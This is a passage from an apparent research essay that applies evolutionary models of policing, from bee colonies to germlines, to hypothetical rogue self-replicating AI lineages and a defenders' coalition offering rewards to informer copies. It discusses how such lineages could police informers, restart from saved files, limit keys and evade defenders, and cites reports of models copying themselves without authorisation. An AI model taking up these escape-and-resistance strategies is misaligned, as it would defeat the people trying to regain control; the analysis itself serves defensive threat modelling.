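If r_z is 0.80 and c is 0.1, r_a must be above 0.4 for policing to succeed. When one copy takes up policing alone, r_a can be far lower. In a group of N members whose policing is otherwise unrelated, r_a is only 1/N, which comes from the member's correlation with itself. Adding the policing rule to a file that all the copies load would bring r_a close to 1, so a rule that fails when one copy adopts it alone could succeed when all of them receive it.

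The need for policing also depends on how quickly copies drift apart. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, recounts a disagreement between Leo Buss and John Maynard Smith about animal bodies. An animal grows from a single cell, so its cells differ only through new mutations. Maynard Smith thought these were rare enough that relatedness stayed essentially perfect and restraint was enough to keep cells cooperating. Buss thought they were common enough to favour policing. A rogue lineage could imitate growth from a single cell by regularly deleting its running copies and restarting them all from one saved file. That would erase most of the drift, and perhaps most of the need for policing, but also whatever the copies had learned.

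### Does low relatedness really favour policing?

In the 1995 formula, a member's loss from policing is multiplied by the group's output, so members of a ruined group lose almost nothing by policing. El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010) relaxed that assumption in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing* and found that selection favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness.

A small change to the formula shows why. Suppose each unit of policing lowers a member's own success by a fixed amount c, however well or badly its group is doing. The member then gains from policing if r × (1 − r) > c. When r is near 1, there is little selfishness to suppress, and when r is near 0, too few other members share the policing trait for policing to make much difference to the group. With c = 0.1, policing spreads between about r = 0.11 and r = 0.89. If c is more than 0.25, it doesn't spread at any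 value of r.

The upper limit has hardly changed, so the result for near-identical copies still holds. The change is at the lower end, where a swarm of unrelated models, like the one Anthropic warns about, might be too mixed to evolve policing at all. Defenders would have the best chance of dividing such a swarm without producing models that police the others.

El Mouden and colleagues also found that policing never becomes complete if it can't recover everything that selfishness destroys. Policing is harder to evolve in large groups and when relatives compete with each other. If the copies that a guard saves then crowd its close copies off the same servers, the guard's lineage gains little. They conclude that policing may be harder to evolve than biologists had thought. But policing persists more easily than it first spreads, so a short campaign of offers that established it in a lineage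 might leave it in place after the offers stopped.

### Who pays for the guards

If policing helps everyone, each member would prefer that others did it. A second-order free-rider, which cooperates but leaves its neighbours to punish cheaters, does better within the group than a member that both cooperates and punishes.

Frank's 2003 paper includes a simple model in which cooperators can expel selfish members. There are two periods. Members act selfishly or cooperatively in the first, some cooperators pay to expel selfish members, and those who remain do better in the second. Let d be the cost of cooperating, c the cost of policing, and K the weight of the second period relative to the first. Policing starts to spread if

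c < K(d − r)/(1 − d).

With K = 1 and d = 0.4, members at r = 0.1 would accept a policing cost of up to 0.5, while those at r = 0.3 would accept only about 0.17 and those above r = 0.4 would accept none. Free-riding doesn't eliminate policing, because a group with some guards outgrows a group with none. But in groups of strangers, each guard gets back only a small part of what it contributes.

Expulsion would be a bad choice for a rogue lineage facing defection offers. In the model, an expelled member gets nothing in the second period, but a copy that Birch expelled would still know Birch's addresses and could sell them to the coalition. A lineage would have to delete its cheaters, or change every address and key before expelling them, and either would raise c.

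A group can also make support for policing compulsory. In *Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games* (2015), a fixed tax on cooperators to support punishers let a cooperative outcome survive at lower mutation rates and from a wider range of starting points. Defection increased when taxed cooperators competed with untaxed ones. A rogue lineage could build the tax into its copying script by reserving a share of each new server for monitoring, but a copy that could edit the script could remove this requirement.

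Copies can also share the burden of policing by coordinating. Scientific American describes a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which every cooperator can benefit from punishing cheaters if enough of them do it together. A lone guard in Birch would be in danger, but copies that can exchange messages could count the volunteers before any of them took a risk.

Left to themselves, members probably wouldn't share the work equally. In Frank's 1996 paper, members differ in resources, and those with more use their surplus for policing until everyone has the same fitness. Even small differences can divide the work unequally. In one case c was 0.1, half the members had 7.5 per cent more than the average and half had 7.5 per cent less. The richer half did twice the average amount of policing, and the poorer half did none. The guards in a rogue lineage would therefore tend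 to be the copies on the best servers, which gives defenders fewer members to find and corrupt. This division could even help an informer that stayed in place and received its reward in computing power, since it would have the surplus to volunteer as a guard.

### Who polices the police

The guards in these models aren't necessarily honest. Brandvain and Wade found that selection on competitiveness and policing together didn't link the two traits, so a highly competitive member was as likely to be a police member as a civilian. A guard that hoards is well placed to avoid being caught because it knows what the others are watching for.

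To see how much bribery a lineage could stand, return to the original formula and suppose that defenders have bribed a fraction b of the guards, who still cost as much as before but suppress nothing. Policing now pays only if

(1 − b) × (1 − r) > c.

At r = 0.80 and c = 0.1, policing stops being worthwhile when half the guards are corrupt. If each corrupt guard also does as much damage as an honest one prevents, perhaps by locking loyal members out of their accounts, it stops being worthwhile when only a quarter are corrupt. Clandestine organisations have faced this danger when informers infiltrated their internal security units.

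A second layer of guards could watch the first, but it would also take resources. If it takes as much as the first layer, c doubles to 0.2 and policing spreads only when relatedness is below 0.80, so our r = 0.80 lineage would gain nothing from policing. Mutual policing avoids the need to keep adding layers, because every member watches every other, including the guards. It works less well if the copies with the most resources do all the watching.

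Near-identical guards add another risk because they may all accept an offer to defect or all refuse it. Human guards differ, so a bribe that works on one might not work on a colleague. A lineage guarded by near-identical copies could quickly lose all of them to the same offer.

### When copies can see the offers coming

So far, policing has spread because the members that carried it left more descendants. Copies that read the coalition's announcement could adopt policing without that selection, and some of the conclusions would then fail.

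The threshold r < 1 − c is the most important of these. It compares the burden of policing with the selfishness that selection has already produced, whereas copies with foresight would compare it with the defection they expect. A lineage at r = 0.95 loses only 5 per cent of its output to selfishness. If it expects the offers to raise that to 30 per cent, full policing that uses 10 per cent of output is worth adopting before anyone has defected. High relatedness then helps policing instead of hindering it, because an argument that persuades one copy is likely to persuade the rest, and a group that adopts a rule together has no free-riders at the start.

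A lineage that planned ahead could also avoid the delay that evolving populations face. Brandvain and Wade found that these populations could keep a stable mixture of police and civilians for very long periods, and that they approached complete policing over on the order of 1/(mutation rate)² generations. If one copy in 10,000 carried a relevant mutation, that would be about 100 million generations. A lineage that planned ahead could adopt complete policing in one software update. That would also get it past the stage at which policing is too rare to be advantageous, and if policing persists more easily than it spreads, selection might then preserve what the copies had chosen.

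Even with foresight, guards would use resources and might defect. Copies that care only about their own survival would still prefer that others supply those resources, and a guard that expected its lineage to lose would have good reason to sell its information early, before the price fell. A lineage that thought this through might decide not to use guards. It could instead restart its members from a saved file every few days, or give each of them so few addresses that an informer would have little to sell.

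## Whether rogue AI lineages would vary and inherit enough to be selected

Sorting and adaptation both need lineages to police differently and to pass the difference on. Living things make copying mistakes whenever they reproduce, but computers copy files perfectly, so it is less obvious where differences between AI lineages would come from. Restarting every member from one saved file would give informers less time to go astray, but it would also erase the differences that selection works on.

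### Breeding or wild evolution

The current debate began with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), which used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, the variation affects how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit it. Hendrycks thought competition between companies would meet all three. Companies would adapt AI agents to many uses, keep the successful ones and copy their rivals' better designs. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it would usually do better. He also expected evolution to be fast, because millions or billions of AI generations could pass in one human lifetime.

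Boudry and Friederich answer in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. Using a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they ask how closely a process resembles textbook evolution, in which changes are small, individuals inherit only from their parents, and nobody plans the changes. AI development differs on all three counts, because engineers replace whole designs at once, companies borrow from one another, and people choose which systems to keep, much as farmers choose which cattle to breed. If customers want docile systems, this selection may favor obedient AI.

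But Boudry and Friederich make an exception for AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without supervision, as rogue lineages do, and agree that such AIs could be gravely dangerous. We can therefore learn little about Ash and Birch from the comparison with breeding, though the points about planned changes and borrowing still apply to them.

*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without them. According to the summary in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the paper comes close to the backfire claim by warning that any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help AIs escape it.

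Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, accepts this for feral AI but disputes how close that situation is and how badly it would end. He points out that in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of agents that rewrite their own code, people still set the tests that decide which agents reproduce. If some AIs did escape, he expects an arms race like the one between malware and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because Boudry and Friederich themselves cite most computer viruses as replicators with no source of variation, and only some viruses mutate their own code.

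The warning about imperfect control isn't specific to policing either. A lineage could also lose fewer members by hiding from the coalition, keeping its members from reading the offers, or sharing goals as Cedar does. Selection would favour whichever of these worked best given its drawbacks, as long as some lineage already had it and could pass it on.

A commenter on Boudry's essay observed that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into their ancestors. The first rogue lineages would likewise start with the traits their developers trained into them. If they all came from a few commercial models, they might differ little in how readily they police one another.

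### What has copied itself so far

Müller and colleagues' *Reply to Boudry* (2026) cites work by Pan and colleagues at Fudan University as evidence that AI systems have already replicated without being explicitly prompted. It also cites models that copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. Müller and colleagues say this replication isn't yet a result of evolution, but think it could lead to uncontrolled evolution. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. The principle supports guarding against self-replication in general, but it doesn't settle whether defenders should make offers to lineages that have already escaped, because withholding offers could also be dangerous.

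*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) explains why the kind of copying Pan and colleagues demonstrated isn't enough for evolution. A language model can't normally read its own weights. An agent with a command console and access to the weight files can copy them and start a new instance, but the new instance is identical. Having those files within reach is already an unusual advantage, and the agent and its copies would still have to find new servers, pay for them and avoid defenders for many generations.

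Hintze's experiments tested whether language models could reproduce with errors that their descendants inherit. Each model's "genome" was a 1,791-byte program that, when run, trained a new model to recite the program's text. Any mistakes in the recitation became mutations. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 offspring genomes were exact copies. All the mutations were fatal, because almost any change breaks working code. Hintze then added 1,027 bytes of comments, which have no effect when the program runs. This time one mutant survived, and all 20 of its children inherited its altered comment.

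So a language model can pass on new variation, at least under highly artificial conditions. The models had about 1.2 million parameters and did nothing but reproduce, inside a sandbox that ran every step for them. Hintze also tried having a small pre-trained model, Qwen3-0.6B, teach its offspring. The teaching took billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and days of computing, and the offspring learned only part of what the parent knew. Hintze considers the method infeasible for large models at present. A rogue lineage would therefore probably copy its weights exactly, and most of the variation would have to come from other sources.

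### What could carry a policing trait

A new copy could inherit policing in at least four ways.

| Carrier | What it might contain | Where differences come from | Which copies receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A trained tendency to watch siblings | Further training | All copies of that file |
| Instructions | A rule to check signatures before sharing keys | Edits by members | All copies that start from that text |
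| Notes | An account of how an informer escaped notice | A member's experience | Copies that start from that member's notes |
| Shared software | A program that logs traffic or revokes access | New versions | Every member that installs it, related or not |

Accidental copying errors would add very little variation. Boudry and Friederich quote a mutation rate for animal, plant and fungal cells of at most one in ten billion per base pair per generation. At the same rate per bit, a 50-kilobyte set of instructions would change about once in 25,000 copies. A terabyte of weights would pick up about 800 errors per copy, but a lineage could detect them by comparing the copy's digital fingerprint with the original's.

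Notes would produce differences much faster. If a Birch copy records the warning signs it missed before a sibling turned informant, its own copies start with that lesson. Organisms mostly can't pass on what they learn this way, and Müller and colleagues regard the ability to do so as one reason AI evolution could outpace biological evolution.

Inheritance can be quite unreliable and still be enough. In the earlier model with 10 policed members among 1,000, policed membership grew by a factor of 1.35 × 0.9 = 1.215 per period under the offers. Suppose existing members keep their policing but 30 per cent of new copies lose it, which is about the share of Hintze's offspring genomes that contained errors. The factor becomes

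(1 + 0.35 × 0.7) × 0.9 = 1.12,

and the ten policed members become about 97 after 20 periods instead of 491. Their number would fall only if more than about 68 per cent of new copies lost the trait.

Text and software can also pass between lineages. Boudry and Friederich argue that such transfers blur lines of descent and weaken natural selection. They are right about selection, but weakening it wouldn't help the defenders much. If Ash installed Birch's traffic monitor, the offers might stop favouring Birch over Ash, but only because both lineages would then have policing.

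### When every copy is exact

If all rogue copies came from one file and carried the same instructions, luck and circumstance would determine which copies defected in response to offers. Selection would then have no heritable differences to act on, however many generations passed.

A population with several ancestors is different, because sorting needs variation only at the start. Even if Ash and Birch copied themselves perfectly forever, the offers would still favour Birch, since exact copying preserves the difference between them.

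Exact copying rules out adaptation, and selection may push lineages towards it. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection usually lowers mutation rates. Hintze notes that a language model, unlike any organism, could lower its own rate to zero. Policing could also enforce exact copying. If Birch accepted only members whose files matched a signed original, it would shut out any copy that had found a better way to police.

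Defenders would then face a well-policed opponent that had stopped changing, and would have time to study it for weaknesses. But Birch would also stay well policed after the offers ended. In Hintze's evolving models, the parts of the genome that selection didn't act on drifted. A lineage with imperfect copying might similarly lose its policing over time once policing no longer helped it survive.

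### When descendants differ from their parents

A capable AI might write a successor that has little in common with itself. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces random mutation with a branching tree of programs, each with fixed probabilities of designing particular successors. In this model, a program's fitness is the share of computing power that people give its descendants. For rogue lineages, fitness would instead depend on which servers they could take and keep.

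Long-run success in this model depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, which is the geometric mean, over many generations, of the average fitness of a program's descendants in each generation. A policed program that grows by a factor of 1.215 under the offers but designs only unpoliced successors, whose factor is 0.90, has a lineage exponent of 0.90. An unpoliced program that designs policed successors has an exponent of 1.215, and if the two programs start with equal numbers, its descendants are ahead by the third generation. A defender who looked only at the programs' current behavior would therefore misjudge which one is the greater long-run threat.

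Fitness doesn't have to rise in Harris's model, since a program may design worse successors. But Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit and every program has some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, fitness concentrates at the highest value the programs can reach. Copying a weight file would be an easy way to lock in a success. Perfect copying alone prevents adaptation, and constant redesign can throw away whatever worked, but a lineage that did some of each could keep its gains while trying alternatives. Rogue copies could easily end up doing this by leaving their weights alone and rewriting their instructions.

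In the model, AIs don't communicate with each other, and programs can't change how they design successors in response to what people do. Harris's results therefore don't cover a lineage that deliberately starts policing because it has read the coalition's announcement.

### Selection, learning and planned change

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) compare how quickly a population adjusts to new conditions by different means. In their model, each generation faces one of two conditions, and only individuals that took the matching action leave offspring. To apply this to defection offers, we could suppose that only policing members leave copies in a generation with offers, and only non-policing members do in a generation without them. This all-or-nothing selection is much harsher than any real campaign, but it makes the speeds easy to compare.

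Let p be the share of generations with offers and f the fraction of a lineage's members that police. The lineage grows fastest when f equals p. Otherwise it loses growth, measured as a logarithm per generation, of

p × ln(p/f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

With p = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the loss is about 1.76. The size of a lineage with the ideal 90 per cent policing, relative to one with f = 0.1, would typically grow by a factor of 5.8 per generation. If the ideal lineage started as one member in a million, it would make up half the population after about 8 generations, or after about 16 if it started as one in a trillion. Selection among fixed behaviours, which Lo and Zhao call Darwinian evolution, corresponds to sorting. It would never produce such a lineage if none existed.

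When individuals can learn and pass on what they learned, the speed of adaptation no longer depends on how many had the right behaviour at the start. A lineage that learned to raise its policing from 10 to 50 per cent would cut its loss from 1.76 to 0.37. Adaptation is faster still when agents generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best, which is close to deliberate adoption, as long as they learn well enough. More variants always help, but with diminishing returns: even on the easiest problems, going from 10 variants to 100 only doubles the gain in speed.

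Agents that test their own variants can also pursue the wrong target, in which case more searching leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner. If Birch judged its guards by how many informers they caught, it might end up with guards that accused loyal members. Lo and Zhao find that natural selection can eventually correct such mistakes, but perhaps slowly. Defenders might therefore benefit from a lineage's early mistakes in policing, even if its later attempts worked.

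### When a lineage itself reproduces

Policing is partly a trait of the group, since a copy needs siblings to monitor. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) discusses how new units of evolution arise, with partnerships between humans and AI in mind. For a composite to become such a unit, the composite itself has to reproduce, vary and pass on its differences. Beaver dams affect evolution, but they don't reproduce, since beavers have to build each one afresh.

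By this test, Birch reproduces if ten of its copies move to another provider and set up the same system of mutual monitoring there, but not if it only grows from 100 members to 1,000. Sorting doesn't require reproduction, but selection could refine a whole system of guards only if such systems produced others like them. A single copy can take a rule in a text file with it, but an arrangement in which particular copies watch particular siblings would have to be rebuilt in each new group.

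### Which routes each position leaves open

None of these researchers discusses offers to defect. Their assumptions lead to different conclusions about how policing could spread when applied to rogue lineages.

| Position | Sorting | Adaptation | Deliberate adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | Open | Open, and fast | Open, since AIs could edit their own code |
| Boudry and Friederich | Open once AIs reproduce unsupervised | Weaker if lineages share features or redesign themselves | Open, since they expect planned changes |
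| Müller and colleagues | Open | Open, and faster than in biology | Open |
| Hintze | Open if lineages differ at the start | Closed if all copies are exact | Not tested |
| Harris | Open if descendants keep the trait | Open if locked copies preserve gains | Outside the model |
| Lo and Zhao | Slow if policing is rare | Faster if copies inherit what members learn | Fastest, if lineages judge their policing correctly |

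Rainey's test bears mainly on adaptation, which it would limit to traits that a single copy can carry unless whole lineages also reproduced.

Boudry and Friederich give the best reason to doubt that AI lineages would evolve like bacteria, which is that intelligent agents can plan their changes. Their argument makes gradual adaptation less likely, but it doesn't make rogue lineages less likely to end up policed, because agents that can plan could also adopt policing deliberately.

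Defenders could check whether sorting is possible. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have a reproducible way to tell when an AI deployment can evolve. Defenders could start with the copies that informers hand over. They would compare the instructions and notes of different lineages, then see whether copies of those copies still policed one another. If the lineages were alike, the coalition could make its offers with much less fear of sorting, though it would still need to worry about what the remaining copies might decide to do.

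## How insect colonies and animal bodies suppress cheaters

Biologists have compared insect colonies in this way for decades, though nobody can do the same for rogue lineages yet. A honeybee colony has one queen and up to 50,000 female workers. Workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which grow into males. A worker that spends her time laying is a cheater, because her nestmates feed her sons while she does less for the colony.

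Hardly any of the workers' sons grow up. Ratnieks's *Male Production* describes how the biologist Kirk Visscher bred colonies in which all the queen's sons would be pale and half of any workers' sons would be dark. Among thousands of males, he found about one worker's son per thousand. Workers' sons are this rare mainly because workers eat one another's eggs, a behaviour known as worker policing.

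### Why a worker gains by eating her sister's eggs

A male bee has no father, so he carries only one set of chromosomes, all from his mother. A female carries two sets, one from each parent. We can therefore calculate a worker's relatedness to a male as the chance that he carries a copy of a gene picked at random from her.

The queen's sons are the worker's brothers. A gene picked at random from the worker came from the queen with probability 1/2, and if it did, a brother has a 1/2 chance of carrying it too. If the gene came from the worker's father, her brother can't have inherited it. Her relatedness to a brother is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25.

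For another worker's son, both halves of the genome matter. A gene from the queen is also in the other worker with probability 1/2, and she passes it to her son with probability 1/2, which contributes 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125. A gene from the father is in the other worker only if the two share a father. When the queen has mated equally with k males, that probability is 1/k. A shared father makes the gene certain to be there, because a male has only one set of chromosomes and puts all of it into every sperm. The other worker again passes it on half the time, so this part contributes 1/2 × 1/k × 1/2 = 0.25/k. The total is

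0.125 + 0.25/k.

If the queen has mated with two males (k = 2), a worker is equally related to the queen's sons and to other workers' sons, at 0.25. If the queen has mated with more than two, the worker is more closely related to the queen's sons, so she gains by replacing other workers' sons with them. She is always most closely related to her own sons, at 0.5, so she can gain both by laying eggs and by eating other workers' eggs.

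| Queen's mates (k) | Worker to queen's son | Worker to another worker's son | Worker to worker (r) | Workers expected to lay without policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 54% |

The last column comes from Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*. Suppose that e workers lay, w workers work, and nobody eats any eggs. Workers' sons then make up most of the males, which doubles the weight of a male in the calculation, so a worker's own son counts as 1 and a nephew counts as r, the same as a sister. One more layer gains (1 − r)/e by replacing some nephews with sons, and loses 2r/w because the colony raises fewer young queens and males. Gain and loss balance when the share of workers that lay is

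(1 − r)/(1 + r).

Honeybee queens mate with ten or more males, so the relatedness formula predicts that about half of the workers should lay eggs. In colonies with a queen, fewer than one in a thousand do, and relatedness alone can't explain such a low rate. For a lineage of AI copies with r = 0.95, the same formula predicts that under 3 per cent would cheat even without policing. This agrees with the earlier result from Frank's model that near-identical members need little policing.

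### Moving eggs with forceps

In 1989, Ratnieks and Visscher tested whether honeybee workers can tell worker-laid eggs from queen-laid ones. They collected queen-laid eggs from colonies with a queen and worker-laid eggs from colonies without one. They placed both kinds in neighbouring cells of the size bees use for rearing males, then put the comb into another colony, behind a grid that kept its queen away. An hour later, many of the worker-laid eggs were gone, while queen-laid eggs remained. All 15 colonies tested discriminated in this way, and fewer than one in a hundred worker-laid eggs survived to develop.

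Guards also make mistakes. In experiments of this kind, workers typically removed about 98 per cent of worker-laid eggs but also about half of the queen's. When researchers left the queen's eggs where she had laid them, workers wrongly removed just under a tenth of those in male cells over two days, and the queen soon replaced most of the lost eggs. Honeybees can tolerate the mistakes of strict policing partly because eggs are easy to replace. A rogue lineage that wrongly deleted a member would lose little if it had a recent backup, but more if that member held the only key to a group of servers.

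Honey bee workers lay a larger share of male eggs than their small share of adult males suggests, because policing removes many of the eggs. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, used a variable enzyme to identify the mothers of male eggs in four colonies of 30,000 to 40,000 workers. He collected eggs either every two hours or after a whole night. Eggs that couldn't be the queen's made up 8 of 413 in the two-hour samples but only 4 of 1,549 in the overnight samples, where policing had more time to remove them. At the rate he measured, half of the worker-laid eggs disappeared within about 27 minutes. From this he estimated that workers lay around 7 per cent of male eggs, although the data fit anything from 4 to 14 per cent. Only about one worker in 10,000 lays them, or three or four per colony.

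The share of male eggs that workers lay is therefore about 70 times the share of adult males that are workers' sons. The coalition in the invented case would risk a similar undercount if it judged Birch's loyalty by the number of informers that reached the coalition, since guards might have stopped many others.

### From punishment to deterrence

Eating workers' eggs removes the results of cheating and can also discourage workers from laying. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) showed with a mathematical model that a worker whose eggs are almost certain to be eaten does better to help rear the queen's young. Workers don't have to understand this, because over many generations selection reduces the number that try to lay.

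The model predicts fewer laying workers in species with more effective policing. *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) reports that pattern in nine species of wasp and the honeybee. In these colonies, workers that were more closely related to each other laid more eggs, apparently because they were policed less effectively. In colonies without a queen, where policing normally stops, closer relatives laid fewer eggs, so relatedness does promote restraint, but policing can hide its effect.

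Queenless honeybee colonies give some idea of how much policing limits egg-laying by workers. About 40 per cent of their workers lay eggs, compared with between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent in colonies with a queen. That isn't far from the 54 per cent predicted for colonies without policing. However, a colony that loses its queen also can't replace its workers and will soon die, so it can only produce a last batch of males. In a healthy colony that lost only its policing, fewer workers might lay eggs.

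Controlling what members receive can work better than punishing them later. Honeybee workers decide which larvae become queens by giving most of them too little food and too small a cell, and only 0.01 per cent of female larvae become queens. In the related *Melipona* stingless bees, queens and workers develop in identical sealed cells, where the adults can't control a larva's development, and up to 20 per cent become queens. The colony needs only one or two a year, and its workers kill the surplus. Ratnieks and Wenseleers attribute this excess to larvae being able to choose for themselves. A rogue lineage could use the honeybee method by never giving an ordinary member enough keys or computing power to set up on its own. Someone offering members a deal to defect would find that limit harder to exploit than a threat of deletion.

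### Comparing species

If relatedness explains policing, policing should be common in species whose queens mate many times and rare in other species. The evidence on this prediction has changed over time.

Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, collected genetic data on 50 species of ants, bees and wasps. They tested whether the share of males born to workers depended on how closely workers were related to other workers' sons and to the queen's sons, allowing for the tendency of closely related species to be alike. They found no significant link. In 30 of the 43 species where relatedness alone would favour rearing workers' sons, workers produced fewer than a tenth of the males. They concluded that colony efficiency mattered more than relatedness. Laying workers neglect other work, fight one another and lay more eggs than the colony can rear, so the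 rest of the colony can gain by stopping them regardless of relatedness.

Two years later, Wenseleers and Ratnieks published a larger comparison of 109 species. According to Ratnieks's summary, workers policed in all 7 species where they were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and in only 7 of the 34 where they weren't. Among species with data on adult males, workers' sons averaged 0.14 per cent of males in the 15 where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14 per cent in the 75 where they were more closely related to other workers' sons. The link remained after allowing for shared ancestry among the species.

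So relatedness matters, although much of the variation is still unexplained. Hornet workers police one another even when their queen has mated only once. Foster and Ratnieks (2001) suggested another reason why workers might eat the eggs of close relatives. A worker whose mother mated once is more closely related to her sisters than to any nephew, so killing males as eggs, before they have eaten much, leaves more food for sisters.

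Comparing colonies within a single species should give better evidence than comparing species, since the colonies differ in fewer other ways. In the wasp *Dolichovespula saxonica*, workers police only in colonies where the queen has mated more than once, as the theory predicts. But Hammond and Keller list four ant species in which differences between colonies contradict the theory.

The case closest to AI copies is a Caribbean ant, *Platythyrea punctata*, whose workers produce daughters without mating. Nestmates are practically clones, so none of them can gain by favouring one nestmate's eggs over another's. *Worker policing without genetic conflicts in a clonal ant* (Hartmann, Wantia and colleagues, 2003) reports that the ants still attack nestmates that start to reproduce when the colony already has a reproducer. The likely explanation is again efficiency, because a colony with too many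 egg-layers has too few workers.

This weakens the idea that near-identical copies have no reason to watch each other. Identical members can still waste resources by all doing the same job, as happened on a small scale when AI agents independently chose the same name for a branch of code. A rogue lineage might therefore monitor its members just to coordinate them, and that monitoring could also catch informers. Offers to defect wouldn't have caused such policing, but they would still favour the lineages that had it.

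Who polices a colony depends on its size. In small colonies, such as those of bumblebees, the queen can eat most of the workers' eggs. One queen can't supervise tens of thousands of workers, but mutual policing grows with the colony, because each added worker is a potential guard as well as a potential cheater. Mutual policing also avoids relying on a single central guard, which informers could destroy in a rogue AI lineage by exposing it. The guards may still be selfish, since in some species workers eat other workers' eggs and lay their own.

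### Workers that get past the guards

Strong policing also gives an advantage to any cheater that can avoid it. In rare "anarchistic" honeybee colonies, many workers lay eggs that their nestmates leave alone, possibly because the eggs smell like the queen's. In one such colony, which arose naturally in Britain, about half of the patrilines (groups of workers that share a father) were producing males, so cheating that nestmates can't recognise isn't always confined to one patriline (Châline 2004).

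Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen that polices them. In the stingless bee *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, some larvae in worker-sized cells evade control by growing into miniature queens. These make up 86 per cent of the queens reared but head only 22 per cent of colonies, so they are less likely than normal-sized queens to head a colony.

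The most destructive case began in 1990, when beekeepers moved Cape honeybees from southern to northern South Africa, where other beekeepers kept a different subspecies, the African honeybee. Unmated Cape workers can lay eggs that develop into females, which no other honeybee workers normally do. *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing* (Martin, Beekman and Wossler, 2002) describes how the descendants of a single Cape worker spread through African honeybee colonies as an almost clonal lineage. They lay eggs even when the host colony has a queen, and the hosts' guards fail to remove them. The parasites multiply, the host colony dies, and the surviving parasites find another.

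A cheater that ruins its own group normally dies with it. The Cape lineage survives because its descendants can move to other colonies, and it was dangerous because African honeybees had no history of policing against it. Birch's defences might fail in the same way against a hoarder from another lineage that passed Birch's signature checks. Such a failure could help defenders, but a hoarding lineage that spread by taking over others would also be a rogue population, and it might be harder to control than Birch.

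Policing can also continue after it stops helping the colony. Châline, Martin and Ratnieks describe a colony with no queen and no prospect of a new one in *Worker policing persists in a hopelessly queenless honey bee colony (Apis mellifera)*. Over 12 per cent of its workers had active ovaries and many laid eggs, but policing continued and the colony lost its last chance to produce males. Policing rules that once protected a rogue AI lineage could likewise become a burden after the threat changed, which gives defenders some reason to vary their methods.

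### Starting again from one cell

Most animal bodies are less genetically mixed than a honeybee colony because each grows from one fertilised egg. Biologists call this a single-cell bottleneck.

Suppose a tenth of the cells in an early, simple organism are cheaters that divide faster than they should and contribute nothing. If each new organism starts from one of these cells chosen at random, nine-tenths of the new organisms contain no cheaters and one-tenth contain only cheaters. The all-cheater organisms fail, and their cheating genes are lost. If each new organism instead starts from ten random cells, only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, are free of cheaters. In most of the others, one or two cheaters live among cooperators and can take advantage of them. If the founders are unrelated and contribute equally, relatedness within the organism is 1 with one founder and 0.1 with ten.

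The disadvantage of starting from a single cell is that the offspring is small. *Mutation, Multilevel Selection, and the Evolution of Propagule Size during the Origin of Multicellularity* (Roze and Michod, 2001) modelled groups of cells that reproduced by releasing pieces of different sizes. When mutations harmed both the cell and the group, the size of the piece depended mainly on how much the group gained from being large. When mutations helped the cell but harmed the group, selection could favour starting from one cell even though this produced smaller adults. More conflict within the group can therefore favour a life cycle that prevents cheating without detecting or punishing it.

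A rogue lineage that restarted from one saved file would be using the same method. Judging by the bee and body examples, such a lineage wouldn't necessarily evolve from one like Birch. Defection offers might favour lineages that restart often over lineages with guards, particularly if restarting takes less computing power than guarding.

### Setting reproductive cells aside

A bottleneck purges cheaters once per generation, but a body has to last until then. In many animals, the embryo sets aside the cells that will produce eggs and sperm and uses the rest to build the body. This process, called germline sequestration, happens within hours of fertilisation in fruit flies. If a skin or liver cell later starts multiplying for its own benefit, its descendants can kill the animal but have no route to the next generation.

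Leo Buss argued in *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987) that germline sequestration, the early setting aside of cells that will produce eggs or sperm, evolved because it stopped cell lineages from competing for that role. Michod and Roze incorporated the idea into models of how cooperating cells became organisms. In these models, a germline reduces the variation that selection within the body can act on, partly because its cells divide fewer times and so pick up fewer mutations.

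*Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline* (Radzvilavicius, Hadjivasiliou and colleagues, 2016) offers a different explanation for why some organisms set egg cells aside early, one that doesn't require cheating cells. Each cell contains many mitochondria, which supply it with energy and have their own genes. When a cell divides, it distributes its mitochondria at random, so one daughter may receive more damaged ones than the other. If mitochondrial genes mutate slowly, an organism benefits from many cell divisions before it makes eggs, because the divisions produce some eggs with mostly good mitochondria and some with mostly bad ones, and selection removes the latter. If the genes mutate quickly, the extra divisions mainly add damage, so it is better to set egg cells aside early.

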